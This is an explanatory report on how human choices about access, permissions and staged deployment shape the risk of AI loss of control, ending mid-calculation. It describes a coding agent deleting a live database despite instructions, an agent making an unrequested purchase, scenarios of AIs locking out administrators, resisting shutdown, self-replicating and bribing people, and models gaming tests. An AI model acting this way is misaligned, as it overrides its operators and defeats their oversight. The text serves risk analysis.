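# Human decisions on the path to AI loss of control, and what access limits and staged deployment can stop

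## What is loss of control, and where do people make the choices that lead to it?

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early days of computing. It has grown with general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions in many fields, and with agents, which are models that carry out a task by taking a series of actions with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Unlike a model that only answers questions, an agent does not need a person to act on its output.

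Much of the research examines whether models can evade the people who oversee them and whether they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what their developers or users intended. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, adds that a capable system with a harmful tendency brings about loss of control only if people deploy it where it has, or can gain, the opportunity to do harm. People decide what the system can access, who may use it and whether it keeps running after something has gone wrong.

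Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some find even human extinction plausible. Others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They also do not always mean the same thing by the term. Bengio and colleagues deal mainly with active loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight. They distinguish it from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their oversight is no longer effective.

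### Two definitions and a deleted database

The European Union's definition of loss of control bears most directly on companies. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It is one of four risks that every company signing the code's safety chapter must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter.

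Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition. In their glossary, loss of control means that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The body of their report is worded slightly more loosely, requiring only that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible". If a country could stop a rogue system only by switching off its own data centres for a month, the case could meet the looser definition but not the one in the glossary, because the country would still have a clear path to regaining control.

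Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applied the European definition and the 2025 wording of the international definition to a real incident in which a coding agent wiped a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. The incident fits the European definition, because the people in charge had failed to direct the agent reliably, but it does not fit the international one, because they regained control easily.

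Stix and colleagues think the European drafters did not mean to include such mishaps, for two reasons. None of the concrete scenarios they collected from the literature has such a small outcome, and the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The first reason is weak because they had picked works about the implications of future AI progress, which are not about incidents like a lost database. The second is much better, but it narrows the definition by size and not by duration. In the code, difficulty of reversal contributes to a systemic risk but is not required for one.

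Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writers on the subject never establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whether control has been lost then depends on whose control is being considered and at what level. A business can lose control of its records while the developer of the agent that deleted them keeps full control of the agent. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, because the system disrupts what they were trying to do. On this account, partial losses have long been common.

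How broadly loss of control is defined determines whose choices count. Under the European wording, read literally, an employee who lets an agent write to a live database has already made a choice that can lead to loss of control. Under the international wording, much more has to go wrong first, and the focus shifts towards the developers of the most capable models and the operators of critical systems.

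### Three degrees

Stix and colleagues propose grading loss-of-control events by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), instead of arguing over a single boundary. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 scenarios that at least one of four prominent definitions could cover. They then graded the outcomes of the 12 scenarios that were concrete enough to estimate a monetary cost.

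The mildest degree is deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Examples include the deleted database and a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without asking, after its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, for instance because people have to shut down or replace critical servers. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be; human extinction is the standard example.

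The dividing line between deviation and bounded loss of control stands at about $1.4 billion in losses. It derives from a risk assessment of 2011 in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. Stix and colleagues adjusted the sum for inflation. The same agencies had set a much lower bar, $100 million, for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so the choice of line looks somewhat arbitrary. It turns out to make no difference to the 12 scenarios. The scale is logarithmic, from 0 for a loss of $1 to 100 for a loss of $550 trillion, so that a loss of D dollars scores

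100 × log₁₀(D) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

The dividing line is 62. The lowest-cost scenario, at roughly $30 billion, scores 71. Eight of the 12 scenarios count as bounded and four as strict under either threshold.

Persistence is the weaker part of the scheme. Stix and colleagues lacked better data, so they used the same dollar estimate for both measures, reasoning that harm which takes longer to interrupt costs more. A system that does little damage but that nobody manages to switch off would therefore score low on both, although most people would call it a clear case of lost control. They also concede that loss of control may happen gradually, with no identifiable moment when it occurred, and that some deviations may be early signs of something worse. Both points are reasons to look at the choices people make well before any damage can be measured.

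### What a system can reach, and who can use it

For choices about a system in use, Stix and colleagues distinguish between deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is what people use the system for, and in what setting. An army runs a smaller risk when it has a model transcribe archive documents than when it uses the model for targeting, although both settings are military. An affordance is a resource or channel through which the system can affect the world, such as internet access, an email account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). A permission is an authorisation to act through an affordance.

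Suppose a shop uses an agent to follow what people write about it on a social media site. The agent's connection to the site is an affordance. If the staff allow it to read posts but not publish them, it has read-only permission. An agent with permission to post but no connection to the site could not post anything. Under the rule of least privilege, a system gets only the permissions its task requires, so this agent would be limited to reading. A permission also differs from an instruction. If the staff only tell the agent not to post, they are relying on the model to comply. They don't have to rely on that if the agent's account cannot post.

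The word "access" can be confusing because researchers use it in two senses. Bengio and colleagues use it for what the model can reach, which is roughly what Stix and colleagues call affordances. Samwald and colleagues use it for who can use the model when they suggest "staging the access to the model". For example, a developer might at first let only vetted users send requests to the model, then admit more users as monitoring results come in. User access is a clearer name for this second sense. Staged deployment is the general name for expanding a model's users, uses or permissions step by step, with a review before each step.

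What a model can reach and who can use it vary independently. One developer may limit a model to a dozen vetted firms that each connect it to their payment systems, while another may open a chatbot to millions of people but give it no tools. Restricting who can use a model keeps out many people who would misuse it, but doesn't by itself limit what the model can do for the users who have access. Samwald and colleagues list as possible sources of risk both the tools, computing power and physical systems a model can reach, and its release strategy and number of users.

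### The decision points in order

A decision point is a moment at which a person or organisation could have chosen otherwise and so changed what an AI system was able to do. Over the life of a model the main ones are these:

1. The developer chooses how to train the model and how to test it, including which tools and networks it can reach during the tests.
2. The developer chooses whether to use the model internally, for practical work such as programming or research, often before any outsider has it.
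3. The developer chooses whom to release it to, from a few vetted users to anyone who cares to download its parameters, the learned numbers that make it work.
4. Each customer chooses what to let the model do, by settling the task and the setting and by granting affordances and permissions.
5. When a warning comes, such as a failed test or an unexplained action, the people running the model choose whether to stop it or carry on.
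6. If the risk proves too great after release, the developer chooses whether to withdraw the model from people who already depend on it.

Real cases are less orderly, because developers keep training and testing after release and a warning can come at any stage, including the first tests.

The European code addresses most of these choices. Signatories promise to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks and, as necessary, withhold the model from the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it. They must complete a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and run lighter tests at trigger points along the way. They can tie these points to dates, computing power, user access or affordances. They must also tell the EU's AI Office how they decided to proceed and whether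 anyone outside the company influenced the decision. But the code's safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, so it does not bind a customer who decides what an agent may do on the company network.

People can have the authority to stop an AI system and still be unable to do so. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people who are supposed to intervene need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop the activity. An organisation may have the right to shut a system down but no acceptable way to run essential services without it. In that case, the choice that mattered came earlier, when somebody made the services depend on the system without arranging a substitute.

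### Why analysts look at choices and not only at capabilities

Nobody has agreed on where the danger line is for AI capabilities, which makes it hard to use the simpler approach of measuring what a model can do and acting once it crosses that line. Bengio and colleagues report that experts differ on which combination of capabilities would make loss of control possible, and at what level. Stix and colleagues describe disagreement about individual capabilities, such as whether a system would need to be able to copy itself. Companies' thresholds also aren't comparable. In 2025 Anthropic defined one of its thresholds as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind asked whether a model had already sped up AI development substantially. Neither company defined its threshold in terms of loss of control. There is also no accepted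 way to add capabilities together, although a disaster might well require several at once.

The experimental evidence is inconclusive. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties linked to loss of control in threat models, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. No study rated well on carrying over to real use, and the two studies of autonomous replication pointed in opposite directions.

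Two reviews from the same year disagree about situational awareness, a model's ability to recognise facts about itself and its circumstances. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for it as "weakly implausible", while Bengio and colleagues write that models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests. The rating by Uuk and colleagues deserves less weight here because it rests on systems available up to mid-2025, and they acknowledge that more generous scoring could reverse it. Newer studies will not remove every doubt, however. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to run realistic tests for the most dangerous properties. For example, a fully realistic test of whether a model can spread across the internet would mean letting it try.

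Choices about context, affordances and permissions avoid much of this uncertainty. A company can decide that a model should have no means of renting a server without knowing whether the model could copy itself to one. Stix and colleagues see this as the main attraction of the approach, which they offer as a complement to research on capabilities. They acknowledge that every limit makes a system less useful, so the incentive to relax the limits grows as models improve, and that a sufficiently capable system might persuade people to relax them or find a way around them. They therefore recommend the approach for the present and the near future, but doubt that it will be enough in the long run.

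## Which human choices do published scenarios depend on?

Anyone who writes a detailed scenario about AI loss of control has to explain how the system got its access. Readers can then ask whether the disaster would still have happened if someone had chosen differently. Published scenarios cannot show how likely loss of control is, though, because their writers decide what happens.

### How 130 works came down to 12 scenarios

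Stix and colleagues used three filters to get from 130 works to their 12 scenarios. A passage first had to explain in detail how its outcome came about, either as a story or as a step-by-step argument. It then had to fit one of four definitions of loss of control. These were the European and international definitions, one from the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, and one from a US Senate bill, whose broad definition includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. The last filter required an outcome specific enough to put a monetary cost on, and it removed 28 of the remaining 40 scenarios.

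*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), like Stix and colleagues, criticizes AI safety researchers' accounts of loss of control as vague. The price filter, however, tests only how specific the ending is. One of the 12 scenarios is Leonard Dung's argument that AI will probably lead to human extinction by 2100, which is a deduction from premises rather than a story about particular people. It passed because extinction is easy to price. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this distortion, and they set human disempowerment aside as too uncertain. Four of the 12 scenarios therefore end in extinction partly because the reviewers could price that outcome.

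Economic loss is a crude measure of severity. Stix and colleagues price extinction at $543.5 trillion. They get this figure by averaging the world's total wealth with an older estimate that values each life at $50,000. They price a pandemic that kills between 25% and 35% of humanity at $120 trillion. On their scale from 0 to 100, extinction scores almost exactly 100 and the pandemic scores 96, even though billions of people would survive the pandemic and could rebuild.

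Money measures persistence less well. In one scenario, an email assistant slowly makes its users more anxious and distrustful, and people take years to notice the pattern. Stix and colleagues assume that anxiety disorders rise by one percentage point among US adults, which gives medical costs of $6.3 billion a year and a score of 66. The harm persists because people overlook it, which medical costs don't measure.

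In the same table of estimates, the email assistant costs less than the $30 billion that Stix and colleagues give elsewhere as the lowest cost in the set. So does a scenario in which an AI system steals money by hacking, at $3 billion. The hacking scenario scores 64, just above the dividing line of 62, so the count of eight bounded and four strict cases does not change.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) avoids the problem by first sorting scenarios by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. That is closer to what persistence is supposed to mean, but someone still has to judge which group a scenario belongs to.

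### A security system that locks out its administrators

Three of the 12 scenarios come from *Not Just Superintelligence* (2025), which Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux wrote for a newsletter of RAND, a US research institute. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Mitre and Predd, introduced the newsletter as an experiment in sharing ideas, to complement RAND's longer research. These three scenarios are therefore better read as illustrations than as forecasts.

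In "CyberChain Reaction", organisations rapidly adopt an AI system for computer security, and it sharply reduces the number of incidents. By 2027 many sectors use it. In 2028 it starts to pursue perfect security. It floods staff with alerts, acts without their input, treats their delays as a risk and locks administrators out. When people try to shut it down, it treats the attempts as threats and revokes more of their access rights. Hospitals and ports nearly stop working. People finally take systems offline, but the AI is already established in backups and in firmware, the basic software built into devices. Organisations recover slowly because they have few staff and no access to their records.

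The first choice that matters is adopting the system so widely and so fast. The people who made this choice knew that the system worked, and its success would also have put pressure on them, since an organisation that held out could expect more break-ins than those that had adopted it. If only a few sectors had adopted the system while operators watched how it behaved over several years, the result would have been only a serious local failure.

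Somebody must also have let the system act on its own, and either let it change administrators' rights or failed to prevent it. The likely reason was speed, because an attack can spread faster than a person can approve a response. If each organisation had kept one administrator account that the system could not alter, the national paralysis would probably not have happened. The system could still have blocked legitimate traffic and overwhelmed staff with alerts, but they could have switched it off.

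The flood of alerts in 2028 was a warning, but the operators, who had seen years of good results and now depended on the system, kept it running. Stopping it before the lockout would have prevented most of the damage. Taking systems offline later could only limit the damage, because earlier choices had made recovery hard. People had given the system access to the backups and kept too few staff who could work without it.

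Stix and colleagues estimate the cost at $13.3 trillion, the midpoint of a range from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. They got the range by scaling up the costs of Hurricanes Sandy and Maria to the whole United States. The estimate doesn't show which of the earlier choices would have saved the most money.

### A military system that misreads an opponent

Another RAND scenario begins in late 2025. An AI system in charge of military coordination misinterprets Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones. The action is non-lethal, but China responds rapidly and both sides mobilise AI-directed systems. Other countries in the region deploy autonomous defences with minimal oversight. The systems misread one another's actions, skirmishes become common and diplomacy fails.

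The first decision point is the permission to launch the drones without an officer's order. Whoever granted it knew that the drones could not kill anyone directly, which may have made them look safe to automate, and military commanders are always under pressure to react quickly. If a launch had needed an order, the misreading would first have appeared as a wrong assessment on an officer's screen. The officer might have believed it, but would have had a chance to compare it with other reports, and the scenario depends on nobody having that chance.

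China's leaders then had to decide how to respond to the drones without knowing whether anyone had sent them deliberately. Calling Washington might have ended the matter, but they would have risked looking weak or losing time. A different decision here could also have stopped the scenario by itself.

One commander could have withheld the permission at the start, but once both sides have mobilised, withdrawing it would take an agreement between several governments. Governments in the region could see that a machine's error can start a confrontation, but they handed machines more decisions anyway because their rivals were doing so. A single country that kept people in charge would have faced faster opponents and remained exposed to their machines' mistakes.

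### The committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a much longer scenario intended to predict accurately. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, in a race with China towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. *AI 2027* has two endings, "race" and "slowdown", and recommends neither. In it, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the timeline as roughly the course they thought most likely, though their median date for human-level AI was somewhat later.

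*AI 2027* begins in 2025 with AI agents that have limited access. They ask users to confirm purchases, and most people are reluctant to let them buy anything without oversight. Two years later, the company OpenBrain has turned much of its own research over to AI agents. When its most capable model, Agent-4, shows signs of misalignment, an oversight committee must decide whether to keep using it or to slow down and reassess. The committee has evidence but no proof, and a Chinese competitor is close behind.

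In the race ending, the committee votes to continue, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain establishes that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. A different vote therefore prevents extinction in the scenario, but only because several other things also go well.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, has since published a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain has two American rivals only one month behind. The variant also revisits the point at which the company simply shuts Agent-4 down. A reader commenting on it identified the two assumptions at stake: how far Agent-4 resists, and whether the US government acts competently. If either assumption fails, the committee's vote to slow down may not produce a slowdown.

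The vote also comes late, after OpenBrain has come to rely on AI agents for its research. Without that reliance, its committee would have been deciding about a less capable model that the company needed less, but a rival that automated its research would probably have overtaken the company. Real AI companies face this pressure too. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly believe that they cannot safely slow down on their own, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

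Sceptics doubt that one meeting would decide the outcome. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls the whole scenario speculative science fiction. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) accepts that advanced AI might turn out badly, but guesses that the most likely form of failure is a "hot mess" of many contributing factors with no single cause. A committee vote gives a story the clear turning point it needs. In "CyberChain Reaction", by contrast, the damage builds up through ordinary purchasing and staffing decisions, none of which would have looked decisive to the people who made them.

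### Access that people grant and access that the AI takes

Stix and colleagues distinguish two ways an AI system can gain dangerous access. People can grant it because they misjudge the system, accept more risk for more usefulness, or feel they have to keep up with competitors. The system can also take access that nobody meant it to have, for instance by exploiting a security flaw.

In the military scenario, people give the AI system all the power it uses. The armed forces connected it to the drones and allowed it to launch them. In RAND's power-grid scenario, US utilities first hand over large parts of the grid to AI systems that turn out to be pursuing the wrong target. Later, by 2028, some of these systems block human intervention and seize control. "CyberChain Reaction" is harder to classify. The system locks its operators out, and whether they gave it that power or it took it depends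 on whether they had authorised it to revoke accounts.

The hacking scenario, from a 2022 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, combines both forms in the opposite order. The AI first breaks into other computers, runs illicit copies of itself there and steals billions of dollars. It then uses the stolen money to bribe people into approving its changes to software.

People can prevent the harm by refusing access only if the AI needs them to grant it. If the AI can take access itself, prevention depends on whether the barriers hold against that particular system. People make their choices earlier in those cases, when they decide how strong to make the barriers and how capable a model to put behind them. In the grid scenario, the AI took control of energy systems that the utilities had already connected it to, and its task would have been much harder if it had started without that connection.

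### Does vulnerability have to end in loss of control?

Stix and colleagues expect people to keep granting access until society reaches what they call a state of vulnerability, in which an AI system has, or could acquire, enough capability and access to cause loss of control as soon as something triggers it. They expect this because capabilities will probably keep improving, and the incentive to relax limits will grow with them.

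A malfunction sets off the disaster, and it may or may not involve misalignment. Stix and colleagues call a failure without misalignment a pure malfunction. For example, when users asked older language models about a certain very rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. Even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could prove in advance that a critical system would never have such a fault. The risk also changes whenever somebody changes the model, its tools or its setting. Stix and colleagues conclude that unless the probability of a malfunction is zero, "every deployment is a roll of the dice", and they think it highly likely that society would eventually face loss of control.

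The argument that society would reach a state of vulnerability is reasonable, because it extends incentives that already exist. The argument that vulnerability would then lead to loss of control is weaker. Stix and colleagues write that most pathways from a state of vulnerability lead there, but this doesn't show that loss of control is likely, because the pathways may not be equally probable. They also use the precautionary principle to assume that society is in the unsafe case, which may be a sensible rule for deciding what to do but isn't evidence about what will happen. They don't estimate the yearly risk, so testing the argument requires assumed numbers.

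If the probability of loss of control is p in each year, and the years are independent, the probability of at least one case in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century and approaches certainty over longer periods. If the yearly risk changes, the chance of avoiding the outcome is the product of each year's chance of avoiding it, and the total risk can be very different. Every row of the table uses an assumed starting risk of 1% a year.

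| Yearly risk after the first year | Total over 100 years | Total without any time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Falls by 2% of its value each year | 35% | 39% |
| Falls by 10% of its value each year | 10% | 10% |
| Halves each year | 2% | 2% |
| Is 1% divided by the number of the year | 5% | 100% |

So a risk that never reaches zero does not have to end in disaster. Eventual loss of control becomes certain only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. It does in the last row, where the risk falls to half of 1% in the second year and a third of 1% in the third. Even there, the chance of loss of control would take about 10³⁰ years to reach 50%, so a proof that something will happen eventually may have no practical importance.

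Risk has to fall faster if it is counted per deployment instead of per year. A million independent deployments in one year, each with a one-in-a-million risk, also give about a 63% chance of at least one failure. If the number of deployments doubles every year, the risk of each one has to fall by more than half every year for the yearly total to fall. But copies of one model are not really independent, because they share its faults. They are likely to fail together or not at all, so the chance of at least one failure is lower than the formula gives.

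### Will the risk fall fast enough?

Stix and colleagues' conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that the risk does not fall fast enough. The best argument for this premise is that the risk may have to rise first. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the scenarios that experts commonly discuss require capabilities well beyond those of systems at the time. If the risk is low partly because systems lack these capabilities, progress will remove that protection. Also, when a company replaces a model whose faults it has come to know, it has to start learning about the new model's faults, at least in part, from scratch.

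Testing may not keep up with AI models. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before deployment has become harder because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management remains voluntary, and a company under competitive pressure can relax a voluntary rule. RAND (2026) warns that disruptive and damaging AI incidents may become persistent. This is weaker support for the premise, because the risk of catastrophe could fall even if moderate accidents continue, especially if people learn from them.

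The best argument against the premise is that people will notice the danger in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* holds that loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, so early detection allows timely intervention. On this view, people can learn from incidents such as the deleted database which permissions were too broad, while the damage is still small.

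Stix and colleagues probably also overstate the risk from pure malfunctions. An aligned system that breaks down has no aim that would lead it to hide the fault or resist repair. It can still do terrible damage if people have put it in charge of weapons or a power grid and kept no way to take over, but people can restrict that access. If researchers solved misalignment, the remaining risk could fall a long way even without a guarantee of perfect software.

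Neither extreme in the table is believable. A constant risk of 1% a year for a century would mean that a hundred years of experience made no difference, and nothing in the evidence suggests that the risk will halve every year. For the next decade, it is more reasonable to assume that the risk will stay flat or rise, because capabilities are rising and tests are becoming less reliable. Even a flat 1% a year would add up to nearly 10% in ten years, enough to justify strict limits on access whether or not disaster is inevitable in the long run.

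What happens after that depends largely on how much time researchers get. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo believes alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the current course will not leave enough. The AI Futures Project now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan to slow research, force more transparency from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries. The plan centres on a deal between the United States and China that each side could verify. With such a deal, a committee like OpenBrain's would not have to choose between using a suspect model and letting a rival take the lead.

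## How do risk analyses model a human decision?

To find out whose decision could lower the risk of loss of control, analysts break the path to a disaster into steps and treat some of the steps as human choices. A single yearly probability, such as 1%, doesn't include that information. Most of their methods come from industries such as nuclear power, and two of the oldest are fault trees and event trees. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of both.

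### Backwards from the harm, forwards from a first event

A fault tree works backwards from a harm to its causes. Suppose the harm is that an AI agent runs copies of itself on outside servers and nobody can switch them off. The analyst writes this at the top and works out what must have happened first. There might be five conditions: the agent had a harmful tendency, it had an internet connection, monitors missed its early misconduct, staff kept it running after a later alert, and the last barrier around it failed. All five are necessary, so the analyst joins them with an AND gate. Staff may have granted the internet connection, or the agent may have found its own way out. Either would be enough, so the analyst joins these two with an OR gate.

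A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is enough to cause the harm, but would not be if any one event were removed. This tree has two, which differ only in how the agent got its connection. Staff block one of them by refusing to connect the agent, and both by shutting it down after the alert. An analyst can therefore see which choices lie on every path to the harm before estimating any probabilities.

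An event tree runs forwards from a first event and splits at each later step, usually according to whether a safeguard works. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also describes the bow-tie, a diagram that puts a fault tree on the left of one critical event and an event tree on the right. In its example, people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. The causes on the left include a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and one of the barriers against them is a limit on computing power. The consequences are on the right, with barriers such as an internationally coordinated shutdown. People have to prepare these barriers before the critical event too, so that they are ready to use after it.

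### An event tree with invented numbers

Suppose a company plans to use a new AI agent for programming. All the numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Probability at this step | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a harmful tendency | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Staff grant it network access | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Monitors miss its early misconduct | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Staff keep it running after a later alert | 0.4 | 0.004 |
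| Containment fails | 0.05 | 0.0002 |

Each probability applies only to cases that have passed through all the earlier steps. Multiplying the five gives 0.0002, or one in 5,000. In this simple version, every other branch ends safely. For example, if the monitors catch the early misconduct, staff withdraw the agent.

Halving any one factor halves the total. The total would fall to 0.0001 if the company connected the agent in a quarter of cases instead of half, if staff stopped the agent after four in five alerts instead of three in five, or if the containment barrier failed half as often. Since the benefit is the same, it makes sense to start with the factor that is easiest to halve, which will often be a human choice. A company can change its rule on network access in a day, but researchers still have no reliable way to tell whether a model has a harmful tendency.

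The table leaves out agents that get onto the network without permission. Suppose an agent does this in a tenth of the cases in which staff refuse to connect it. The probability that it reaches the network is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the total is 0.00022. A complete ban on access would lower the total to 0.00004, but not to zero, as it would if the agent depended on staff to connect it.

### When one pressure drives both choices

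Two of the five steps are choices by staff, and the same pressure may influence both. A team with a deadline connects the agent to the network to work faster. The team still faces that deadline when an alert comes and it must decide whether to keep the agent running. If the probability that staff keep it running is 0.8 rather than 0.4 once they have granted it access, the overall probability doubles to 0.0004, even though the technical safeguards are no weaker.

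An analyst can easily overlook that two decisions may be affected by the same pressure. Suppose the company's records show that staff grant access in 50% of projects and would keep an agent running after an alert in 40%. Multiplying the two rates gives 20% as the share of projects where staff would do both. But suppose half the projects are rushed. In the rushed projects, staff always grant access and would ignore 80% of alerts, while in the others they never do either. The averages are still 50% and 40%, but staff would do both in 40% of projects.

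With these averages, a link between the two choices can at most double the total, because the choices can't coincide more often than the rarer one occurs. Links between all five steps could raise the total far more. If the five probabilities were overall averages of this kind and the steps coincided as often as possible, the total would be 0.05, the probability of the rarest step. That is 250 times the product of the five probabilities.

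A second safeguard therefore adds little if it fails for the same reasons as the first. For example, requiring a second manager's signature before staff ignore an alert will not help much if both managers have the same deadline. The company would do better to give the decision to somebody who loses nothing when the project is late.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied this kind of multiplication to the whole path from building advanced AI to catastrophe. He released a draft of his report in 2021 and a later version, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in 2022. The report concerns systems that can plan, understand their own situation and outperform the best humans at certain tasks that bring significant power to whoever does them well. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023)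 lists scientific research, political strategy and persuasion among these tasks.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
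| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith called this figure "highly-unstable" and subjective. Using low-end and high-end values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. A year after writing the report, he raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of the report.

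The decision to deploy a dangerous system is essential to Carlsmith's argument, but it has no separate premise. The second premise covers the incentives to deploy, the third covers how attractive a flawed system looks, and the fourth assumes that somebody has deployed it. The chain also has no step at which people limit what the system can reach or decide whether to stop it. A company could use the five-step tree to compare two rules for its staff, but Carlsmith's chain is too coarse for that. He built it to judge whether the overall danger is serious.

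Several readers objected to how Carlsmith divided up the problem. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that this approach may bias estimates downwards, because it assumes catastrophe happens only if a series of conditions all hold. Nate Soares had raised a similar concern, that it might be more natural to think of many separate routes to disaster. The review proposes asking instead how people could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

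The choice of starting point can change the answer greatly. Someone who gives no step more than an 80% chance cannot get a total above 26% from six steps, but could reach 51% with three. If safety is what requires many steps, the same caution lowers the estimated chance of safety instead. If reaching a safe state took six achievements, each 90% likely given the ones before, its probability would be only 53%.

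Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically sound, so the objection is about how people choose the numbers and which routes they leave out. Omitted routes are less of a problem for Carlsmith's chain than they could be, because a premise such as "some deployed systems" covers many routes at once. The objection about choosing the numbers is harder to answer. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises and again got about 5%, but he doubted that this removed much of the bias, since he had become used to thinking in terms of the original six.

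### Expert estimates and networks

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, replace one person's judgement of a few broad premises with several experts' estimates of much smaller steps. Their risk figure is the product of how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm results. The work has six stages:

1. Choose a small set of scenarios that represent the wider risk.
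2. Break each scenario into parts that somebody could estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, using past cases where possible.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Have experts estimate how each part of the scenario changes with those scores.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total harm.

An analysis of cyberattacks breaks the risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage. An expert might be asked to assume that a certain task is the hardest a model can solve, then estimate how likely a criminal group with that model is to write a particular piece of malware. The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. Each gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence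 in that range. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the ranges and calculates the total risk each time, so the spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts were.

A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work by people who know both AI and the field in question. Murray and colleagues therefore also tried using language models as experts. The models' estimates agreed closely with those of only one of two groups of human experts, so the human groups also differed from each other.

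They also checked the method in a small experiment. They falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before a cybersecurity expert reviewed all 12. He objected to all three false ones. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with plenty of past cases to compare against.

For the final stage Murray and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability can depend on other events. Unlike a plain multiplication, it can include a shared cause. In the programming example, the shared cause could be commercial pressure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all projects are under heavy pressure. In those, staff grant access 90% of the time and would keep the agent running after 70% of alerts. In the others, both figures are 10%. The averages are still 50% and 40%, but both choices now occur together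 in

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.32

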